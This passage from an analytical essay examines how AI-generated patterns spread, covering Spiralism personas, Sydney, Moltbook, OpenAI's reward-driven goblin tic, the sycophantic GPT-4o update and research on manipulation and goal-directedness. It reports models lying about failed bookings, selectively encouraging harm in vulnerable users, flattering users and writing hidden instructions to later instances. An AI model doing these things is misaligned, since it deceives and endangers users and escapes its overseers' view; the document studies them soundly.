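A commenter on Lopez's post thought that the talk of parasites left out the users' reasons. People who believe they have met a conscious being in distress will try to help it, and posting odd texts on Reddit takes little effort. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning that Christians believe it. Another reader liked the omission, because the claims that spread best will do so whether or not they are true. The first commenter answered that we can't predict which claims those are without knowing why people choose to pass them on.

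Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite if its host is happy to help, and that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the AI gave them. The commenter seems right that beliefs are needed to explain the sharing. But selection can act through misguided altruism. If people pass on pleas from apparently suffering AIs more often than other chatbot replies, their kindness gives those pleas higher fitness.

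Alternatively, little may have spread between users. Jacobs reports that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre sees Spiralism as a modern form of the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to computers that communicate like humans. User and model then draw each other further from reality. This could happen separately in thousands of conversations and, if models have similar tendencies, lead to similar themes.

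Several observations support this. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and assumed that someone had stolen or leaked them. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, the conversations drifted towards gratitude, mysticism and rows of spiral emojis. Lopez also got Spiralism-like behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, so it can't have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025. But Lopez was trying to bring the behaviour out, and some of it may have come from the prompts.

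Long conversations seem to make such drift more likely. TechRepublic describes Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and questions about a model's identity moved several models away from their usual assistant character, while coding and writing tasks moved them much less. Brinsa describes a Stanford analysis of chats in which people made delusional statements in short bursts and chatbots kept the ideas going. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote. A chance remark about awakening could therefore grow into a whole mythology within one chat.

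### Douglas's predictions, checked in December 2026

Douglas wanted to know whether the comparison with parasites could predict anything, and made four predictions. They rest on the idea that how a parasite spreads affects how much harm it can do and still spread. A parasite that needs a long relationship with its host does badly if the host collapses, but one that spreads through contaminated soil does not need the host to stay healthy. Similarly, a persona that a user talks to every day for months should become fairly mild, while one that spreads by getting manifestos into training data needs the user to function only until the manifestos are uploaded.

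Douglas first predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to lasting relationships and others to rapid posting, or some to Reddit and others to Discord. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Coverage from August and September 2026 identifies no separate strains and describes much the same mixture of spirals, hidden knowledge, AI rights and requests to spread the word that Lopez had described a year earlier. Lopez's follow-up also describes individual users spreading seeds, making spores and running websites. Douglas had said this sort of mixing would count against the parasite comparison.

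On present evidence, the first prediction has failed, but the failure is weaker evidence about selection because the population shrank. Douglas had warned that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, but accepted that the comparison would then be of little use for predicting what happens.

The second prediction was that seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights, spreading seeds and forming dyads would all persist because they help the pattern survive, while the imagery would change. Spirals and alchemical symbols would drift or give way to something else, such as get-rich-quick talk. The behaviours did persist in the 2026 accounts, but so did the spirals. Jacobs still lists recursion, resonance, fractals and, above all, the spiral.

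Douglas had allowed that spirals might be useful. Production bias is a simpler explanation, because models that keep writing about spirals will put them back whenever copying loses them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found something similar in the mystical language of their evolved messages. But news reports are a poor way to test this prediction, because a persona that talked about money instead might never have been counted as Spiralist. A better test would search for the behaviour without using the imagery as a search term.

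Third, Douglas expected that if AI companies suppressed the personas, subtler versions would evolve to get past the defences, perhaps within months. OpenAI did suppress them, which reportedly led to a sharp fall in posts. The coded messages and symbols that Lopez found came before most of the suppression, so they can't be a response to it. Newer models can still produce Spiralism-like behaviour under some conditions, but this could be the old tendency that training didn't fully remove. Moving a persona to another company's model does get around OpenAI's defences, but users did this deliberately. So far there is no clear evidence for the prediction, although a persona that evaded detection well wouldn't appear in the reports.

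The fourth prediction was that there would be more very mild cases of harm, continuing severe ones and fewer in between. Douglas was particularly unsure of this prediction, and nobody can yet check it. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, credits Lopez with the insight that many cases appeared benign and that psychosis was the exception. Severe cases did continue. Brinsa describes lawsuits alleging that Gemini and ChatGPT deepened users' delusions, in one case before the user's suicide. He also describes a man who armed himself after a Grok character reportedly told him that people were coming to kill him. But these people were not reported to have picked up a persona from anyone, so their cases are not evidence about strains. Brinsa also describes a study of 391,562 messages, but they all came from 19 people who had reported harm, so the study can't show how common mild cases are. Testing the prediction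 would require measuring harm in a broad group of users at two times.

### Sydney's route through training data

An earlier persona, Sydney, reached new models more slowly and without seeds. Sydney was the internal name of the Bing search engine's chatbot, which became famous in early 2023 for talking about its relationship with people in an emotional and seemingly sincere way. Within weeks, Microsoft changed the chatbot so that users could no longer bring Sydney out. By then, its conversations had spread across social networks, blogs and newspapers, and they went into the training data of later models along with what people had written about them.

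Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, compiled a set of texts for studying what other models picked up of the Sydney persona. They asked 12 models from five companies to write children's fairy tales with a hidden meaning. Each model wrote with no system prompt, with the long original Bing prompt, and with only "You are Sydney" as the prompt. The stories covered six topics, such as how humans and AI live together, and each featured one of the 21 possible pairs of seven animals. The set has 4,536 texts (12 models × 3 prompt conditions × 6 topics × 21 pairs) and about six million words. Some of the texts are refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests under the original Bing prompt.

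The short prompt contains nothing about Sydney except the name, so any resemblance to the original has to come from what the model learned in training. Milička and Bednářová give repetition as an example. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had chosen an unsuitable method for picking each word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not have this fault, yet as Sydney it wrote a fable in which one animal admits "I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake" and the other answers in the same rhythm. If the habit did come from Sydney's old transcripts, a technical fault in one system became a feature of the character in another, much as a misread "six" became "51 days" in the chain letters.

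One fable is weak evidence, since Claude may write like this anyway. The collection could be used to compare how often such repetitions appear in Claude's stories as Sydney and in its stories with no system prompt. It also includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, versions of which ran the original chatbot. Most of the other models were trained after Sydney became famous. If "You are Sydney" changes the newer models' stories much more than those of the older two, the published transcripts are the likely reason.

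Sydney didn't need a goal to get this far. Journalists and bloggers copied its words because they were startling, and AI companies collected those articles along with the rest of the web. People wrote Spiralist manifestos hoping for the same result. Sydney's name is a useful marker of its influence, but it will be harder to tell whether the manifestos succeeded, because GPT-4o and Gemma could already produce their themes. A later model that talks about spirals might have learned to do so from the manifestos, or it might have the same tendency as models that never saw them.

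### Moltbook and the trouble with timing

Moltbook's rules let humans watch but not post, which should have made spread between AIs easier to observe there, but agents have owners who can tell them what to write. According to *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026), the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, with over 62,000 posts and more than 2.3 million comments. Agents there soon seemed to have invented a religion called Crustafarianism. A theme like this that appears in hundreds of posts may have passed from agent to agent, or a few people may have posted it as a joke through many accounts.

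Li used timing to distinguish posts that people prompted from posts that agents made on their own. Moltbook agents normally check the site at regular intervals, a cycle called a heartbeat, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Posts that break the rhythm therefore suggest human prompting, which is why Li suspected human involvement in most of the site's viral phenomena.

*Form Without Function* gives reason to doubt that inference. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data, 99 had gaps between actions with a standard deviation at least 0.7 times the average gap, which the study classes as irregular. Yet these accounts were clearly automated. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Irregular posting is therefore not a reliable sign that a person is doing the posting, at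 least among the most active agents. Automation also does not rule out human authorship, because a script can post a person's words thousands of times.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that after one of their posts got many upvotes from other agents, they posted more and their writing moved further from the character in their profile. This looks like agents learning to seek approval, but they may also have been imitating the people in their training data, who post more when others like what they write. Or their owners may have noticed the upvotes and told them to keep going, which would produce the same pattern.

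The study also found that each community developed its own norms and that agents objected when others broke them. Agents may have picked up these norms by reading one another, but owners who gave their agents similar instructions may also have sent them to the same communities. Researchers could test these explanations by assigning identical agents to communities at random, as the Music Lab experiment did with its listeners. If the communities still developed different norms, the owners' choices could not explain the differences.

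## Habits traced to training rewards

People who studied Moltbook could examine only the posts. A company that trains a model can also look up how it scored the model's answers, and OpenAI has used such records to trace two habits to their likely causes. An optimizer was involved in both cases, although one habit also passed from model to model in a way that resembles copying.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

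In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its new model, GPT-5.1, for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines these as recurrent expressions "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, and the company wasn't especially alarmed.

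Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have produced a more even spread. The prompt could explain some of the clustering, since a model that tries to be playful may mention goblins without any special reward.

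OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task without either word. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As with Upworthy's headlines, comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the creatures just appear more often in tasks that score well.

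The creature answers may also have been funnier or more colourful. If so, training may have rewarded playfulness, and goblins may have spread only because playful answers mentioned them. Sober would call this selection for playfulness but only selection of goblins. Someone could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower base without the prompt. Both conditions use the same model, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under another.

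The process up to this point was optimization, but the next step was closer to copying. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, which a later model learns to reproduce. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A later model could pick up the habit from these examples even if no reward favoured it, much as a participant in a transmission chain picks up the previous person's mistakes. Whether this step also involved selection depends on how OpenAI chose the examples. If it preferred answers with high scores, the reward that shaped the earlier model's answers also influenced which of them were copied.

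GPT-5.5 looks like a case of such inheritance. OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. But GPT-5.5's training started before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly. To separate the effect of the old examples from that of the reward, OpenAI would have to train one model on the old examples without the reward and another on cleaned examples with the reward.

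OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction hides the tendency without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblin mentions back.

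The reward explains why mentions of goblins became more common, but not how they began. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The first mentions probably came from production bias, as did the first "pass this on" in the imaginary forum.

### How far a trained habit spreads

The goblins led to an experiment on why some habits stay in the context where developers trained them and others spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to put the word "goblin" in their answers. They trained each model under only one system prompt, then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. They repeated this with 15 training prompts and three more habits (flattery, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests), producing 120 fine-tuned models.

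How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Llama learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap between that prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points in one experiment, so the habit was largely confined to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues think a model's default character underlies all the characters it can play, so training that changes the default affects them all. Supporting this, habits spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default and confinement to the training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

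This makes OpenAI's goblins slightly puzzling, because the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, yet the habit spread beyond that prompt. Earlier training may be part of the reason. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then taught it flattery under other prompts, the gap for flattery fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, which could leave its characters less separate than those of a freshly fine-tuned model. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward.

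Zhao and colleagues largely confined the habit to the training prompt by adding a penalty for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt. In Llama, the share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 50.5% to 6.1% under other prompts, while it went from 60.1% to 64.0% under the training prompt.

### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

A reward based on users' ratings reflects what users like, whereas a reward for nerdiness reflects what a company wants from a model. User ratings therefore make training more like the forum, where readers decide what spreads. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

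OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the user ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

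Users' approval then influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of people in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for flattery, and it went ahead. Choosing between two versions is a much less precise form of selection than scoring huge numbers of separate answers. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard, since people who give flattery a thumbs-up are likely to favor it in an A/B test too.

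OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It calls its fuller explanation an early assessment and doesn't compare models trained with and without the ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The update could reach ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users directly, so the flattery didn't need to spread from user to user.

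### Simulated users who like the wrong things

An experiment can isolate the effect of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model went into the next round.

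In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give the model a poor rating if it mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the model learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly. Harmful behaviour of this kind appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

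Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of therapy users who did. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. It could identify them from background information that, for example, made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The same result occurred without describing them as gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

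Training can lead a model to give harmful advice to vulnerable people and good advice to everyone else without the model having a plan, although the behavior looks planned. The rewards differed between the groups, and the model learned a different habit for each. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though it was sometimes willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

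The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Filtering changes which behaviours can succeed in training, so it favours those the filter misses.

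All of these users were simulated, and some were unrealistic. In a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful, the users who went ahead always had a good experience. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to manipulate people if enough of the ratings reward manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real users' ratings reward it.

It also does not show that the model came to care about ratings. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for that kind of goal, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated it on the open model Olmo 3. The test uses made-up documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users. A model that had learned to seek reward should side with the grader more often after more reinforcement learning, but Olmo 3 did not. However, its rewards came from automatic checks of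 its answers, and a model trained on people's approval might behave differently.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) made the competition between texts explicit in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different backgrounds, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to reproduce the version the majority picked. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

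El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals. The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means audiences chose the trained model's text 55% of the time. The percentages in the table are the shares of texts that another model, GPT-4o, judged to have the problem before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: problem | Llama: gain | Llama: problem |
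|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% to 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.7% to 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 points | 26.7% to 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 7.5 points | 1.6% to 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% to 1.4% |

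Across both methods, the problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The abstract reports relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales, it pairs Llama's gain from one method (6.3 points) with the larger rise in deception from the other (14.0%). Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular.

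El and Zou also showed pairs of sales texts to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That is very close to the simulated result, which makes the simulated audience more credible for this task. But people may have preferred the trained model's texts because the writing was livelier, not because of the occasional false claim. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the training didn't reward them for it.

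The simpler training method resembles selection on a forum, but El and Zou built it to produce texts that win, so it is optimization, like the search for mind viruses.

### Short-sighted learners in a population

An outer loop that selects among learners can produce behaviour that none of the learners' own training encourages. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Developers can discourage the second method by training the learner only on its current score, not on the later effects of its choices.

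Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sightedness persists when the training method changes. In one test, an agent cooperates or defects in each round, and its score also depends on its previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current score, so a short-sighted agent should defect. But cooperating adds a full point to the next score. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. If agents trained to be short-sighted mostly cooperate, something in the training must favour giving up current points for future ones.

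With ordinary training, the agents almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. Each agent still learned only from its current score, and replacements were based only on scores from the last round of each interval. Yet in large populations with short intervals, the agents often cooperated.

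One reason the agents cooperate is that the outer loop works over a longer period than they do. An agent that cooperated in the second-to-last round of an interval scores higher in the last one and is more likely to be copied. This can't explain why cooperation also appeared when the outer loop acted after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain that case with an example of five agents that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 0.5, because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation, and the outer loop copies it over a second agent. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, but the original now suffers from its own defection and scores −0.5. If nothing else changes, both defectors score −0.5 in the following round, and copies of the cooperators replace them over the next few rounds.

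This result can also occur without an outer loop. A learner without one mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. In that case the agent's current and previous moves were usually the same, so cooperation tended to go with better scores, and the agent treated the correlation as causal.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented cooperation by giving each agent its own copy of the game and rotating the agents through the copies, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% with ten agents and an outer loop that acted every round. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' procedure of cutting the link between a choice and its consequences. The population mostly stopped cooperating when cooperation no longer benefited the agent that did it,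 so it was adapting to a consequence that its members had been trained to ignore.

It is hard to say whether the cooperation came from selection or optimization, because population-based training is an optimizer that works by selecting among copies, and nobody had designed its objective to reward cooperation. If forum readers had chosen which agents to copy, and had treated each agent according to its earlier posts, the agents could have become just as patient without anyone defining a score.

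The researchers also simulated a news site where reading about a topic increased people's interest in it and readers who liked what they saw returned more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, it produced more change at the same accuracy. Rotating the recommenders didn't reduce these changes. Because the simulation assumed that recommenders influence readers, it shows only that an outer loop can strengthen that influence.

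Later evidence from language models is thin. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) looked for this kind of shift in people whom a model had questioned about their preferences and found none, but the study had no outer loop selecting models for their effect on people. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer conversations are safe. Pearl (2026), in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*, describes a more literal case of a model shaping its own inputs, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. On 27 occasions during training, an unreleased model wrote work summaries that acted as hidden instructions to its later instances.

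Companies that choose between chatbot versions by A/B test are also running an outer loop. OpenAI's tests include usage patterns as well as ratings. If one version made people more dependent on it, and the test lasted long enough for this to show, the company might keep that version even if its training had scored every reply separately. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the effect was strongest in large populations with frequent copying, whereas a company compares far fewer versions and does so far less often. According to OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, users liked the flattery straight away, so a long-term effect isn't needed to explain it.

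## Tests that tell the explanations apart

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins because it had the scores from training. Most people who want to explain a spreading pattern have only the texts, and different processes can produce the same texts. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. Someone who saw only the discount couldn't tell which method a negotiator used. Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by changing their surroundings and seeing how their behaviour changes.

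The table turns the six explanations into predictions that an investigator could check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Production bias | Models that never met the pattern still write it | Such models almost never write it, even with realistic prompts |
| Population-level selection | Texts with the pattern get more copies than similar texts without it | Both kinds of text get equally many copies |
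| Drift | Gains and losses average out to zero, and different patterns win in separate communities | The same pattern rises in many separate communities |
| Model-level goal | The model changes its wording within a conversation when different wording would spread, and stops adjusting when nothing can spread | It keeps the same wording in every case, though it could write something else |
| Training reward | Answers with the pattern scored higher in training than answers to the same task without it | The scores don't differ |
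| Human authorship | Early copies, or sudden bursts of later ones, lead back to people who wrote, prompted or promoted the pattern | Models produced it in conversations where nobody had asked for it |

Several of these predictions can hold for the same pattern, so one positive result is no reason to skip the other tests.

### Asking models that never met the pattern

An investigator can measure production bias by prompting a model that has never seen the pattern and counting how often the pattern appears in its replies. The model's training data should end before the pattern began to spread, and its context should contain no memories or web pages that might include the pattern. The chatbot on the imaginary forum puts "pass this on" in 1% of its new replies, so the investigator would need about 300 new replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the line at least once.

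The prompts can distort the result. For example, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe themes that mind viruses often share. A prompt that hinted at those themes could make a model seem more inclined to write about them than it is. Using several prompts, including some that resemble what real users wrote, reduces this risk.

If the unexposed model writes the pattern, the pattern can appear without recent copying. The model might still write it because training rewarded it or because the model has the goal of spreading its words. The result also doesn't explain how a line found in 1% of new replies came to appear in 99% of posts. And no model is completely unexposed, since even a chatbot that has never seen the forum was probably trained on chain letters, whose wording depends partly on what earlier readers chose to copy.

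### Comparing copied texts with fresh ones

If selection is at work, the texts people pass on should differ from those the chatbot writes. On day ten of the forum, the line is in 1% of fresh replies and 2.6% of reposts. An investigator who samples 1,000 of each would expect to find it in about 10 replies and 26 reposts. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

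The gap would also appear if readers added the line while reposting. To separate the two causes, the investigator has to match reposts with their originals, then count how many copies each original got and how often copies gained or lost the line. These counts correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. The sample must include replies that nobody reposted, which are the hardest to find because few people save them.

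Even with complete records, the line might succeed because of something that tends to accompany it, such as a warm tone. An experiment can rule this out by showing randomly chosen readers the same replies with or without the line, but it has to be large. If 10% of readers repost a reply without the line and 11% repost one with it, the experiment needs nearly 15,000 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A typical experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss this difference, even though it is enough for the line to take over the forum in a hundred days.

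### Ruling out luck

Luck could explain the line's rise from 1% to 2.6% in ten days if only a few posts get copied. On a forum with 10,000 posts, each equally likely to be copied, luck would typically move the share by about 0.3 percentage points over that time, so a rise of 1.6 points looks too large to be luck. But if only 100 posts a day get reposted, chosen at random, and each gets 100 reposts, the typical swing is about three points and the rise would be unremarkable, even though the forum still has 10,000 posts. The investigator therefore needs to know how many posts get copied, because relying on the total number of posts can underestimate the effect of luck.

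Separate communities provide a better check. If a line with no advantage starts at 1% in each of three unconnected forums, it has a 1% chance of eventually taking over any given forum and a one-in-a-million chance of taking over all three. Taking over all three would rule out luck if the investigator had chosen the line in advance, but someone who searched a million such lines should expect to find one that had done so. Success in several forums also doesn't prove selection, because the same chatbot could be supplying the line to all of them.

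### Changing what spreads within one conversation

The test for a model-level goal follows Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion. Researchers tell the model that a different kind of text now spreads and see whether it changes what it writes. Cherep and colleagues describe a similar case from robotics, where Raffin and colleagues found that a simple oscillator could compete with trained controllers on standard walking tests. Noise in the sensors made the trained controllers perform much worse, but the oscillator kept working because it had never used the sensors. Likewise, a persona that asks for reposts out of habit would keep asking when requests stopped working.

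A model may, however, treat the news as a hint. If a user mentions that stories spread better than requests, the model may write a story because it assumes the user wants one. As a control, researchers could tell the model in other runs that stories have an advantage it has no apparent reason to seek, such as loading faster. If it switches to stories just as often in those runs, it is probably responding to hints. Researchers should also describe the change in words instead of showing the model popular stories, because a model that has just read ten stories will tend to write another.

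If the model doesn't switch, it may still have the goal. It might not believe the news, or it might pursue the goal only in long conversations. Cherep and colleagues draw the lesson from animal research that failing to detect an ability doesn't show that it is absent.

The speed of a change is also evidence. When the forum's readers turned against the line, its share took 52 days to fall below half, because posts without it had to gain ground through copying. A model that wanted its words to spread could drop the line in its next reply if it knew what readers now preferred. A chatbot with no memory and no view of the forum couldn't adapt to the forum's readers, whatever its goals. Retraining on popular posts would take longer, perhaps months, but would change replies in every new conversation.

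Selection among copies and reasoning by a model can also work together. A reader of *Persona Parasitology* objected that AI-written messages can improve without selection, since a model can predict what its audience will like and write that. Douglas expected that both would probably contribute, and compared this to traditional ways of preparing food, which people kept because they worked, even though nobody knew why. A message might then improve quickly within conversations and also change over many copies in ways no model planned, so an investigator would need to test both the model and the population of copies.

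### Looking for a goal inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The square grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers could calculate the shortest routes and so judge every move.

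The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on a habit such as usually heading right.

The model did have a habit of picking up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Similarly, a persona could be good at steering a conversation towards a goal and still ask for reposts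 only out of habit.

The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the map. It identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly and located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore have made some of its mistakes because its picture of the grid was inaccurate, not because its moves weren't aimed at the goal. But some wrong moves would be right on the reconstructed map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is equally good.

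Another probe tested for plans by predicting moves from the model's activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it also predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the activity contained a little information about a longer route.

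A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The study is good evidence that the model represents where it is and where it is going, but weaker evidence that it uses those representations to choose its moves.

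This approach could help explain why a persona fails to adapt. Researchers could train a probe to detect whether the model predicts that a reply will spread, then check whether its wording follows that prediction even when it is wrong. If a persona kept asking for reposts after being told that moderators delete such requests, the probe might show that the model still predicted those posts would spread. But a model that is good at predicting forum posts probably represents which ones become popular, whether or not it has a goal. Researchers would therefore have to change the prediction directly and see the wording change with it.

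Arghal and colleagues had also given the model its goal and knew the best way to reach it. Someone studying a persona would have neither advantage. Nobody knows the best wording for a message that is meant to spread. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-4o.

### Searching records of training and authorship

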